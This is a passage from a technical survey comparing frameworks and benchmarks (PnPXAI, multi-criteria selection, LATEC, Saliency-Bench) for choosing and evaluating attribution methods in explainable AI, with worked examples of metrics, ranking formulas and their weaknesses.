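For example, suppose the probability of "zebra" falls to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 as the most important pixels are removed first, but only to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 as the least important are removed first. The gaps are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, so ABPC is their average, 0.5. A random ordering would score about 0, and a negative score would mean the heat map ranked the pixels roughly backwards.

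Kim and colleagues treat ABPC as a measure of correctness, but the reverse test measures completeness, as the German research centre DFKI notes in its online catalogue of metrics. ABPC therefore mixes the two, so a heat map that is strong on correctness can get the same score as one that is strong on completeness.

PnPXAI can also score continuity and compactness, but the compactness metric in its documentation can give diffuse heat maps good scores. It sorts the attribution values into ten bins and computes the entropy of the counts, which is low when most pixels fall into the same bin. A heat map that highlights every pixel equally is as diffuse as possible, yet it gets the best possible score, 0, because all its pixels fall into one bin.

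### Liver tumours, kidney injury and a survey

Kim and colleagues tested the program on a ResNet50 that they had trained to label slices of CT scans "tumour" or "normal". PnPXAI found 14 applicable methods and tuned each one. The dataset includes outlines of the liver and its tumours, so the researchers could measure how much of each heat map's total attribution and how many of its highest-valued pixels fell inside the outline. Tuning improved both figures for most methods. LIME and Kernel SHAP improved the most, probably because they hide whole patches of the image and the search found better patches.

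The search did not use the outlines, so this is fairly good evidence that a higher ABPC can go with a better heat map. However, Kim and colleagues also counted the healthy part of the liver as correct, reasoning that the network might recognise a tumour from the shape of the healthy tissue around it. A heat map could therefore score well without highlighting the tumour, although a radiologist would presumably want the tumour highlighted.

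In the second case, an eight-layer network used 79 features from intensive-care records to predict acute kidney injury within seven days of admission. Known markers of this condition include creatinine, blood urea nitrogen and an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood. Kim and colleagues ran LRP, Integrated Gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP and looked at the five features each ranked highest. All four ranked creatinine-related features and the filtration estimate highly, and two also picked out blood urea nitrogen. LIME and Integrated Gradients identified the expected markers best and also had the highest ABPC.

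This agreement is encouraging, but it partly tests plausibility, since a faithful explanation of a network that relied on other features would have looked worse. The case also seems to conflict with the program's own rules, because the published table does not list LRP or Integrated Gradients as suitable for tabular data.

Thirty-one developers and researchers from five graduate research groups and one company tried PnPXAI on photographs and scored its features out of 5. They rated its recommendation of applicable methods 4.13 and ranked it the most important feature. Automatic detection of the architecture got 4.06, evaluation 3.97 and tuning 3.94. Of the 27 who had used explanation methods before, 70% said that explanations were hard to trust, 51.9% that they were hard to understand, and 48.1% that methods were hard to find and apply. PnPXAI mainly helps with the last of these complaints,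 which was the least common. The survey measured satisfaction and did not test whether PnPXAI helped anyone choose a better explanation.

### Applicable methods may still be unsuitable

Every method in PnPXAI's library is an attribution method. PnPXAI's filter does not use the user's question, so "applicable" means only that the method can run. The ecologist who wants to know whether an animal classifier regularly relies on grass would get a list of heat-map methods, and so would a visitor asking about one blurry photograph. A rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change would get no counterfactual.

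The filter also left 14 methods in the liver case. A user could pick the one with the highest ABPC, but other faithfulness metrics might rank them differently, and the user may also care about speed or clarity.

### A longer list, with scores from the user

*A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods* (Matejová and Paralič, 2025) starts from a published list of 249 post hoc methods and keeps the 113 that have source code. The user filters them by data type, task type, form of output, whether the explanation is local or global, and whether the method is model-agnostic. The list is much broader than PnPXAI's and includes ACE and many counterfactual methods. ProtoPNet is missing because its explanations are built in.

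The labels on the list are not always reliable. ACE is labelled model-agnostic, although it needs the activity inside the network. In their first example, Matejová and Paralič filter for model-agnostic methods but include Grad-CAM, which their list correctly labels as specific to convolutional networks.

The tool doesn't run any of the methods, so the user has to upload a table of scores with a row for each method and a column for each criterion. The scores can come from the user's own experiments, a survey or a published benchmark. This lets users include criteria that no program can compute, such as doctors' ratings, but they have to do most of the work themselves.

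The user then chooses one of three ways to set the weights. They can rate each criterion from 1 to 10, or compare the criteria in pairs, for instance by rating trustworthiness as seven times as important as informativeness. The third option, CRITIC, calculates the weights from the scores.

### TOPSIS and the Borda count on three methods

In the first example, a ResNet50 detects hateful images on social networks. Matejová and Paralič showed explanations from LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM to 70 people aged 18 to 22, who rated them on a seven-point scale. The weights come from pairwise comparisons by an imagined research team.

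| | Understandability | Usefulness | Trustworthiness | Informativeness | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.234 | 0.151 | 0.476 | 0.053 | 0.088 |
| LIME | 5.46 | 5.41 | 4.99 | 5.33 | 5.47 |
| SHAP | 5.46 | 5.39 | 4.97 | 5.23 | 5.60 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.83 | 4.76 | 4.49 | 4.80 | 4.81 |

TOPSIS, one of the ten ranking formulas, rescales each column so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then multiplies the results by the weights. It ranks a method higher the closer it is to an imaginary ideal, which has the highest value in every column, and the farther it is from an imaginary worst case, which has the lowest.

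LIME matches the ideal on everything except satisfaction, where it falls short by 0.088 × (5.60 − 5.47) / (5.60 − 4.81) = 0.0145. Its straight-line distance from the worst case is 0.559. The TOPSIS score is the distance from the worst case divided by the sum of the distances from the ideal and the worst case, so LIME scores 0.559 / (0.559 + 0.0145) = 0.975. SHAP is 0.022 from the ideal and 0.543 from the worst case, which gives 0.961. Grad-CAM has the lowest score in every column, so it is the worst case and its TOPSIS score is 0.

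The other nine formulas rank the methods from the same table in different ways. One is a weighted sum, like AutoXAI's. EDAS compares each method with the average, and VIKOR penalises a method for its largest shortfall. The tool combines the ten rankings with a Borda count. With three candidates, a method gets 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and 0 for each third. All ten formulas gave the same ranking here, so LIME got 20 points, SHAP 10 and Grad-CAM 0.

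LIME leads SHAP by only 0.02 on a seven-point scale for trustworthiness, the criterion with the most weight, and a difference that small could easily be chance. The Borda result of 20 to 10 doesn't reflect this because it uses only the order of the methods, not the size of the gaps. The agreement of the ten formulas adds little, since they all use the same scores and weights.

### CRITIC and the diabetes example

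In the second example, a doctor at a diabetes clinic wants to explain a random forest's predictions. She finds a benchmark that scored LIME, Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP on 11 criteria for a similar problem. She doesn't know how to weight the criteria, so she uses CRITIC to set the weights.

CRITIC gives a criterion more weight if the candidates' scores on it vary widely and if it disagrees with the other criteria. After rescaling each column to run from 0 to 1, it computes

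C_j = σ_j Σ (1 − r_jk),

where σ_j is the standard deviation of criterion j, r_jk is its correlation with criterion k, and the sum runs over all the criteria. Dividing each C_j by their total gives the weights. The three methods had identical scores for selectivity, interactivity and uncertainty, so those criteria got a weight of 0. The other eight were as follows.

| Criterion | LIME | Kernel SHAP | TreeSHAP | Weight |
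|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | 11 | 10 | 10 | 0.227 |
| Structure | 7.7 | 6 | 7.3 | 0.140 |
| Contrastivity | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.127 |
| Faithfulness | 1.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.127 |
| Stability | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.127 |
| Speed | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.086 |
| Truthfulness | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.085 |
| Fidelity | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.083 |

TreeSHAP came first in nine of the ten rankings and got 19 points, against 6 for Kernel SHAP and 5 for LIME. Only VIKOR ranked LIME first.

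The weights that Matejová and Paralič call objective are objective only in the sense that nobody chose them. Representativeness gets the most weight because its scores tend to be high where those for contrastivity, faithfulness and stability are low. Contrastivity, with scores of 1.1 and 1.2, counts as much as stability, with scores of 0.4 and 1.2, because the rescaling stretches both to the same range. Fidelity gets the least weight of the eight criteria, although a doctor might well put it first. If all three methods had been equally unfaithful, every criterion for faithfulness would have had a weight of 0, and the tool would have ranked the methods on the other criteria without warning the user.

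The scores also come from someone else's model and data. As AutoXAI's results on two diabetes datasets showed, such rankings may not hold for the doctor's own random forest.

### What the sensitivity tests measure

To check whether a recommendation depends on the exact weights, the tool adds the same number, δ, to every weight, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and recomputes the ten rankings. It does this for 20 values of δ between −0.40 and +0.40. LIME came first in 98.5% of the tests on the hateful-image example, and TreeSHAP in 94.3% on the diabetes example. Matejová and Paralič conclude that both choices are robust.

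The scores explain much of this stability. TreeSHAP equals or beats Kernel SHAP on all 11 criteria, so no set of positive weights could put Kernel SHAP first. In the hateful-image example, SHAP beats LIME only on satisfaction. If satisfaction had 30% of the weight and the other four criteria shared the rest equally, TOPSIS would rank SHAP above LIME, by 0.93 to 0.90 (our calculation). The published test changes all the weights together, so it didn't include this combination.

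The problem is clearer in a third example, which uses 23 criteria from a benchmark in which people judged loan applications with the help of explanations. With CRITIC weights, SHAP came first with 29 points, followed by LIME with 20, SmoothGrad with 9 and Integrated Gradients with 2. In the sensitivity tests, however, LIME came first 81.5% of the time and SHAP only 15%. Matejová and Paralič conclude that LIME is the more dependable choice.

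Their appendix suggests a different interpretation. With 23 criteria, the average weight is about 0.043, so adding 0.40 to each one leaves every weight between 0.042 and 0.050. Subtracting 0.40 has almost the same effect. Most of the tests therefore show which method wins when all the criteria count about equally, which is usually LIME. For the two smallest changes, where δ is about ±0.02, SHAP came first in 18 of the 20 rankings. The percentage doesn't show which weights are better, so the choice between SHAP and LIME depends on whether the user trusts the CRITIC weights or prefers roughly equal ones.

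A ranking can also stay the same when the weights change and still use the wrong criteria. All five criteria in the hateful-image example are impressions that people reported in a questionnaire, and none measures whether the heat map reflects what the network computed. A method that drew convincing but false heat maps could therefore rank first in every test.

### How a new candidate can reverse the ranking

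Adding a method that has no chance of winning can also change the winner of a Borda count. Suppose six of the ten formulas rank method A above method B, and the other four rank B above A. A wins 6 points to 4. The user then adds a third method, C.

| | Ranking by six formulas | Ranking by four formulas | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without C | A, B | B, A | 6 | 4 | – |
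| With C | A, B, C | B, C, A | 12 | 14 | 4 |

B now wins, although A and B haven't changed and every formula still ranks them in the same order as before. In four of the rankings, C comes between B and A, which doubles B's lead over A.

Many of the formulas score candidates relative to the best, worst or average one, so removing a candidate can also change the scores of the rest. If Grad-CAM is left out of the hateful-image example, the TOPSIS scores of LIME and SHAP change from 0.975 and 0.961 to 0.85 and 0.15 (our calculation). LIME still ranks first, but a near tie now looks like a clear win. Users should therefore remove hopeless candidates before ranking the rest, and check whether the winner changes when they drop one of the others.

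### Keeping every explanation that no other beats

Some candidates can be ruled out without weighting the criteria. One explanation dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Removing every dominated explanation leaves the Pareto front. In the hateful-image example, this removes Grad-CAM and keeps LIME and SHAP. In the diabetes example, it removes Kernel SHAP and keeps LIME and TreeSHAP. Adding a candidate can remove others from the front, but it can't change whether one existing candidate dominates another.

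*A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski, 2024) applies the rule to individual explanations instead of methods. It runs nine counterfactual methods on the same case and pools the results. For one case, a 24-year-old self-employed man in an income dataset, the methods produced 82 counterfactuals. Five did not change the model's prediction, and 18 more altered something the man could not change, such as his race or country of birth. Removing these left 59 counterfactuals.

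The researchers compared these 59 on three criteria. Proximity is how close the counterfactual is to the original case, feasibility is how close it is to real cases in the data, and discriminative power is the share of its neighbours that the model puts in the same class. Proximity and discriminative power often conflict, because the smallest change that alters a prediction tends to put the counterfactual right beside the boundary between classes. Of the 59, 13 were on the Pareto front. Across the four datasets, the rule removed 83% of the counterfactuals that had passed the earlier checks.

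Thirteen counterfactuals may still be too many for one person to compare, so Stępka and colleagues then chose the one closest to an ideal point, much as TOPSIS does but without user weights. The chosen counterfactual changed only one feature, raising the man's capital gains from 0 to 17,327. They avoided asking users for weights because non-experts find criteria such as discriminative power hard to interpret. But choosing by distance still weights the criteria implicitly. The researchers point out that one version of their distance is equivalent to an unweighted sum, which treats the three criteria as equally important.

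Stępka and colleagues simulated users with 136 combinations of weights and compared their method's choice with the output of each single method. On the income dataset, their method's choice was the best for about 85% of the combinations, and it did worse only when a user put almost all the weight on one criterion. The results were similar on two of the other datasets. On the fourth, FACE often did better, but a person could act on only 3% of its counterfactuals. Stępka and colleagues leave open whether real people make trade-offs between the criteria or simply prefer one of them.

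The size of the front depends on how much the criteria conflict. On AutoXAI's scores for the first diabetes dataset, the rule removes all three SHAP settings and keeps all three lengths of LIME explanation, which are the options Bob should examine himself. In the spam example, it removes none of the six sets of prototypes, because each is better than every other on at least one criterion. As a user adds criteria, the rule will more often remove nothing.

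Dominance also requires scores that mean the same thing for every candidate. Stefanowski recommends multi-criteria analysis for evaluating explanations but notes that current measures depend heavily on the explanation type and do not generalise. If a heat map and a set of prototypes have no comparable scores, neither can dominate the other, and both stay on the front however bad one is.

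## LATEC: whether one ranking of saliency methods holds across datasets and networks

AutoXAI's rankings differed between two small diabetes datasets. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) used a benchmark called LATEC to test on a much larger scale whether rankings hold across datasets and networks. They had reviewed 18 earlier comparisons of heat-map methods for images and found that many covered only a few methods, used one or two metrics for each property, and contradicted each other about popular methods such as Grad-CAM.

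### 17 methods, 20 metrics and three kinds of data

LATEC covers 2D images, 3D volumes such as medical scans, and point clouds, which represent an object's surface as a set of points in space. Each type of data has three datasets and three networks. The image datasets contain everyday photographs, retina scans and aerial views. For each type, two of the networks are convolutional and one is a transformer, which uses attention to combine information from all parts of the input.

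Of the 17 saliency methods, three display attention and therefore need a transformer. The other 14 are attribution methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, LRP and Occlusion. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input image. Expected Gradients uses a sample of baselines instead, so the user doesn't have to choose one. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity for a baseline input. The three CAM methods (Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and ScoreCAM) combine the feature maps of a late layer into a coarse heat map and enlarge it to the size of the image.

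Klein and colleagues did not run the CAM methods on point clouds, which left 378 combinations of dataset, network and method. They scored each with 20 metrics, of which eleven measure faithfulness, six robustness and three complexity. That makes 7,560 combinations once the metric is included, and they scored 50 inputs for each, producing 378,000 scores.

### Deletion, max-sensitivity and sparseness

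Deletion is a faithfulness metric that turns the deletion test into a single number. In LATEC, each step replaces the 50 most important remaining pixels with a baseline value, so a 224 × 224 pixel photograph takes about 1,000 steps. The score is the area under the curve of the class probabilities, and lower is better.

Suppose the program records the probability of "zebra" after removing each fifth of the pixels. With one heat map, it falls from 1 to 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, and the area under the curve is 0.18. With another, it falls to 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and the area is 0.52. The lower score suggests that the first map ranked the important pixels higher. However, the network wasn't trained on photographs full of holes, so some of the drop may come from the damage itself. The ROAD metric is meant to avoid this by filling the holes with noisy estimates based on the surrounding pixels.

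Max-sensitivity is a robustness metric similar to AutoXAI's, but it does not divide by the size of the change to the input. The program makes ten copies of the photograph, changing each pixel by no more than a set amount, and the score is the largest change in the heat map,

max ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖,

where e(x) is the heat map of the original and e(x′) that of an altered copy. Lower is better.

Sparseness is a complexity metric that applies the Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality, to the pixels. The program sorts the absolute attribution values from smallest to largest and computes

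G = 1 − 2 Σ (v_k / S) · (N − k + 0.5) / N,

where v_k is the k-th smallest value, S is the sum of all the values and N is the number of pixels. If every pixel is equally important, G is 0. If ten pixels out of 100 share all the importance equally, G is 0.9. Higher is better, because the metric treats an explanation that uses fewer pixels as simpler.

### Turning the scores into ranks

These scores have no common unit, so Klein and colleagues compare ranks. For each metric, they take a method's median score on each combination of dataset and network, average the medians, and rank the methods from best to worst. For each property, they then report the mean and standard deviation of a method's ranks across the relevant metrics. The standard deviation shows how much the ranks differ between metrics.

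Ranks avoid the rescaling that made AutoXAI's totals impossible to compare between searches. But like the Borda count, they don't show how far apart the scores are, and 17 methods will always fill the ranks from 1 to 17 even if their scores are almost identical.

### How often the metrics agree

On images, the 11 faithfulness metrics rank Occlusion 2nd, 3rd, 3rd, 5th, 8th, 10th, 12th, 14th, 14th, 15th and 16th. The standard deviation of these ranks is 5.1 (our calculation), compared with 4.9 for ranks drawn at random from 1 to 17, so the metrics give almost no indication of how faithful Occlusion is. For LIME, the standard deviation is only 2.9, and most metrics rank it 16th or 17th.

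Klein and colleagues used Levene's test, which compares how spread out two sets of numbers are, to check whether a method's ranks on one property were significantly less spread out than random ranks. They ran the test for each method, dataset and network. On images, the ranks were usually less spread out for Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP. For Occlusion, Input×Gradient, ScoreCAM and DeepLIFT, they were significantly less spread out in only about 27% of cases.

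That is a poor result, because with the researchers' significance threshold of 0.1, about 10% of the tests should succeed even with random ranks. But each test used at most 11 ranks, so it could easily have missed some real agreement. The amount of disagreement was about the same for every dataset and network, so a user can't avoid the problem by choosing a different network.

Occlusion's rank depends heavily on which faithfulness metric is used. Region perturbation, which removes whole patches of the image, ranks it 3rd, while three metrics that change the image in much smaller steps rank it 12th, 15th and 16th. Klein and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that Occlusion also works by covering patches. They found that metrics with similar procedures tend to give similar rankings, so a study that uses several of them can appear better supported than it is. ROAD was negatively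 correlated with the pixel-removal metrics it was meant to improve on.

*DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that process documents, reports a similar split. Five of its faithfulness metrics, including the ABPC score that PnPXAI uses for tuning, gave strongly correlated rankings. Infidelity, AutoXAI's faithfulness metric, did not correlate with any of the others. PnPXAI and AutoXAI could therefore easily recommend different methods for the same network.

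Agreement between metrics does not guarantee that a heat map is good. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that in 2021 Poppi and colleagues outscored leading methods on existing metrics with Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong heat map.

Klein and colleagues respond to the disagreement by using many metrics, so that no single one dominates the average. Shanklin and colleagues instead trace the disagreement to three choices: what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results. If they are right, averaging 11 metrics partly averages the answers to different questions. The average is a reasonable guide for someone with no particular question in mind, but a radiologist who wants to know which parts of a scan would change the diagnosis if removed has a good reason to give deletion more weight.

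### What carries over and what doesn't

Klein and colleagues found that rankings differed only slightly between datasets of the same modality, but a lot between modalities. Most methods also ranked similarly on convolutional networks and transformers. The table gives the faithfulness ranks of six methods, with half ranks for ties.

| Method | Images, convolutional (of 14) | Images, transformer (of 17) | Volumes, convolutional (of 14) | Volumes, transformer (of 17) | Point clouds, convolutional (of 11) | Point clouds, transformer (of 14) |
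|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 1 | 5.5 | 1 | 11 | 7 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6.5 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6 | 6.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Input×Gradient | 10 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 9.5 | 14 | 16.5 | – | – |
| LIME | 14 | 16.5 | 9.5 | 15 | 2.5 | 2 |

Methods rank similarly across networks, except for the CAM methods and LRP. On images, Grad-CAM falls from 3rd to between 9th and 10th, possibly because the late layers it relies on represent different things in different networks. LRP needs different rules for transformers, and Klein and colleagues recommend replacing it on those networks with a method that combines LRP and attention.

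The LATEC paper recommends Expected Gradients as a starting point in many situations because it is consistently among the best methods for faithfulness and robustness. None of the 18 earlier studies had tested it. The recommendation fits images and volumes, but not point clouds. On images and volumes, Expected Gradients came first or tied for first on robustness with both kinds of network. On point clouds with convolutional networks, it came last of 11 methods on faithfulness and second to last on robustness.

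No method did well on everything. On images, Expected Gradients came last of 17 on all three complexity metrics. LRP came first on all three but near the bottom on faithfulness, probably because it highlights so few pixels that it leaves out important ones.

LIME and Kernel SHAP may rank low on images partly because of their settings. Klein and colleagues advise against both methods for complex, high-dimensional data, but they fitted each explanation to only ten altered copies of the image. They divided the image into about 200 patches, and ten copies are far too few to estimate 200 separate effects. PnPXAI's search for better settings improved these two methods the most. The settings can't fully explain the low ranks, though, because LIME ranked near the top on point clouds, also with ten copies.

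### A test on cancer scans

*Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (Ma, Madzia-Madzou and colleagues, 2026) applied LATEC's ranking scheme to a convolutional network that predicts recurrence risk from 3D scans. Ma and colleagues compared 13 methods on 163 patients, using 24 metrics. Six of these measured plausibility, which LATEC leaves out. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT were among the top three for faithfulness, complexity and plausibility, while Expected Gradients did well mainly on robustness.

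This closely matches LATEC's results for convolutional networks on volumes, although Ma and colleagues contrast it with LATEC's overall recommendation. In that part of LATEC, Integrated Gradients came first on faithfulness, DeepLIFT tied for second, and Expected Gradients tied for fifth but came first on robustness. The main difference is ScoreCAM, which had the best average faithfulness rank on the cancer scans but came eighth in LATEC. A user with a similar problem would therefore have done better to follow the matching part of LATEC than its overall recommendation.

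The faithfulness ranking on the cancer scans is still unreliable. The methods' ranks had standard deviations between 3.5 and 5.0, while random ranks among 13 methods would have a standard deviation of about 3.7. The difference between the average ranks of Integrated Gradients (4.7) and Grad-CAM (5.7) is therefore a weak basis for choosing between them.

### Why a tidy heat map can count as complex

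LATEC's complexity metrics agree almost perfectly, but Klein and colleagues doubt that they measure what people mean by complexity. The metrics tend to rank CAM and attention methods as complex, although the researchers thought those methods' maps looked more localised and less noisy than most.

The problem is that the metrics treat each pixel separately. In a heat map of 100 pixels, a solid block of 30 equally bright pixels on the zebra's flank has a sparseness of 0.7. Ten bright pixels scattered around the photograph have a sparseness of 0.9, so they count as the simpler explanation, though most people would surely find the block easier to understand. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about the Gini index and several entropy-based measures, which depend only on the distribution of the values and not on their positions in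 the image.

Sparseness can also penalise a map for correctly highlighting a large area. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the example of an aerial image that is almost entirely forest. Occlusion highlighted much of the forest and got a sparseness of 0.08, while LRP produced a compact but misleading map and got 0.47.

Klein and colleagues advise caution with all their complexity results and recommend developing new metrics or relying on user studies. That Expected Gradients ranks last on images is therefore a weak reason to reject it. A user would have to look at the maps to see whether they are noisy or just cover large areas.

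### Newer networks

LATEC includes only one transformer for images. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks, including several more recent kinds of transformer, using the same 1,000 photographs. One of its metrics was the pointing game, which counts how often the brightest pixel in the saliency map falls inside a box drawn around the object.

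The ranking of methods varied between networks, with an average rank correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order on every network. The correlation was only 0.17 between a convolutional network and EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention, a form that needs less computation than standard attention. Grad-CAM scored 0.98 on the convolutional network and 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, where a randomly placed point would have scored about 0.61. Nishankar and colleagues found that the final feature map of EfficientViT is much flatter than that of another transformer, and Grad-CAM produces a sharp peak in the wrong place.

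This suggests that LATEC's rankings may not hold for newer network designs. It doesn't directly contradict LATEC, because LATEC has no metric for whether a heat map falls on the object, and CAM methods stand out in both studies as sensitive to the network. PnPXAI's check that a method can run would not catch this problem, since Grad-CAM runs on EfficientViT without error.

The pointing game also inflates good results because the boxes are large and usually near the centre. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on three networks. When Nishankar and colleagues instead measured the share of total attribution inside the object's exact outline, those scores dropped to between 0.51 and 0.60, and no method scored above 0.60 on any network.

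Another of their results supports LATEC's use of medians. Grad-CAM++ had an average max-sensitivity of 18.1 on one transformer, but the median was 2.0 and the worst image scored 523. They also found that scores for faithfulness correlation, which LATEC also uses, were all close to zero, and the differences between methods were consistent with chance (p = 0.57). LATEC repeats the calculation 100 times per image instead of 20, which should reduce the noise, but ranking methods on this metric could still turn chance differences into ranks.

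### Saliency-Bench and human annotations

In *Saliency-Bench*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) compared six methods on eight image datasets in which people had marked the relevant regions or outlined the object. They measured each heat map's overlap with the marked region and its scores on the pointing game and the insertion test. The insertion test adds pixels to a blank image, most important first, and records how quickly the class probability rises.

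RISE did best overall. With the network ResNet-18, it had the highest insertion score on five of the eight datasets and the second highest on the other three. But insertion closely resembles RISE, since both reveal parts of an image and record the network's output. This gives RISE the same kind of advantage that Klein and colleagues found for Occlusion, so the result needs support from other faithfulness metrics. RISE also had the best overlap score on five datasets, which offers some support, but overlap measures agreement with people, not faithfulness.

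Rankings changed more between datasets in Saliency-Bench than in LATEC. On the same network, Integrated Gradients had the lowest insertion score of the six methods for gender classification (0.36) and the highest for object classification (0.72). Saliency-Bench uses only one faithfulness metric, and averaging over 11, as LATEC does, would probably reduce some of these changes. But a user with a single dataset may well care about the variation that averaging removes.

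The written summary can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues say that Grad-CAM tends to identify the relevant regions better than other methods on lung nodules and pancreatic tumours, but in their table of results it has the lowest overlap of all six methods on both datasets, with both convolutional networks.

### Text and tables

LATEC leaves out text because language models have their own explanation methods and metrics, which would make a large comparison across both text and images impractical. *EvalxNLP* (2025) partly fills this gap with a program that runs eight attribution methods on text transformers and scores them on faithfulness, plausibility and complexity, so users can compare methods on their own model.

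For tabular data, researchers can sometimes avoid the disagreement between metrics by creating a problem for which they know the correct attributions. *XAI-Units* (2025) does this with small models built by hand. The correct attributions have to be specific to each input, however. If a model multiplies two features, the first matters a great deal when the second is large and not at all when it is zero. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) notes that some existing benchmarks give each feature only one importance for the whole dataset, so they can't be used to check an explanation of a single prediction. It instead estimates each feature's contribution by intervening on the inputs.

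Tests with known correct answers have not found a single best method either. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) tested attribution methods under several controlled conditions and found none that was best in all of them. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) tested five methods on synthetic tables and found that correlation between features affected explanation quality more than the choice of method did. When correlation was high, MAPLE, which fits a simple model to similar cases, did better than methods based on Shapley values. LIME's explanations worsened most as the number of features grew. A selection framework for tables should therefore probably measure how correlated the features are before recommending a method.

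Synthetic data may not resemble a user's real data, which is one reason Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) used about 50 real datasets in *BEExAI*. Without known correct explanations, they had to rely on metrics, but they also scored random explanations as a control. A method that can't beat these is not worth considering, whatever its rank. LATEC has no such control, and Klein and colleagues say it does not assess whether any method is faithful in general.

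### Heat maps only

LATEC contains no prototype or clustering method, and most of its metrics could not score one without major changes. The deletion metric, for example, needs an importance value for every pixel, and neither ProtoPNet's matching patches nor ACE's groups of fragments provide this directly. As with AutoXAI, the user has to choose the type of explanation first. Comparing heat maps with prototypes requires a different kind of benchmark, such as FunnyBirds, which uses artificial images of birds.

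## The no free lunch theorem: why no attribution method suits every purpose

Two attribution methods can run correctly on the same network and input and still give different explanations. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this happens and asked practitioners what they do about it. Theoretical work traces much of the disagreement to the methods describing the effects of different changes to the input. No attribution method can therefore be best for every purpose, but a selection framework could still work if the purpose were specified.

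### Measuring disagreement

Krishna and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and finance companies in the United States. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. They considered two methods to disagree when they put different features at the top, put them in a different order, or differed on whether a feature had raised or lowered the output. One data scientist had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. They did not count differences in the numbers as disagreement, since nearly all of them thought that values from different methods are not directly comparable.

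The researchers turned these complaints into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also hold the same position. If LIME's top three features are age, prior offences and sex, and Kernel SHAP's are prior offences, age and type of charge, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 0. Sign agreement and signed rank agreement also require the features to push the output in the same direction. The other two compare how the explanations order a set of features the user cares about.

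The experiment covered LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (the average gradient over noisy copies of the input), Gradient × Input (the gradient times the feature's value) and Integrated Gradients. One network predicted risk scores for criminal defendants from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the features were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, so the methods tended to reverse each other's order for those defendants. Feature agreement, the share of top five features that two methods have in common, was higher, but any two sets of five features out of seven must share at least three.

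Disagreement was worse on news articles, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored regions or individual pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked regions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 across pixels.

On the tabular data, the gradient methods split into two groups. The plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients consistently agreed with Gradient × Input, but the two groups disagreed strongly with each other. Random error would not produce such a regular pattern.

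### How practitioners choose

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants picked Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and Gradient × Input in only 7.0%. Their most common reasons were that one method had better theory behind it or was newer (33%), that its explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). An explanation that matches intuition is plausible, but it may not be faithful to how the model works.

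Fourteen participants had encountered disagreement in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb to resolve it, five had no way of resolving it, and two suggested a metric such as fidelity. These numbers are small, but a newer survey had similar results. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners why they had chosen their explanation method. Of these, 52.9% cited ease of use or good documentation, 47.1% cited popularity and 29.4% cited rigorous research.

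Voting among the methods would not solve the problem. Chaszczewicz describes a 2021 argument by Neely and colleagues that agreement between methods is not a proper test of an explanation, because such a test assumes one of the methods is already nearly ideal. Several similar methods could also outvote a better one.

### Eight methods as one procedure

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight attribution methods are versions of one procedure. Each fits a simple model g to the network f around the input x₀, and the coefficients of g are the attributions. In general form,

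g* = arg min over g in G of E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)], with ξ drawn from Z.

G is the class of simple models, which are linear for all eight methods. ξ is a random change to the input. Its distribution Z defines the neighbourhood, the set of altered inputs on which g should match f. The loss ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g, and a valid loss averages zero only if they agree everywhere in the neighbourhood.

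| Method | Neighbourhood of x₀ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Add normal noise, with its size shrinking to zero | Gradient matching |
| SmoothGrad | Add normal noise | Gradient matching |
| C-LIME (LIME with continuous noise) | Add normal noise | Squared error |
| Integrated Gradients | Multiply the whole input by a random number between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
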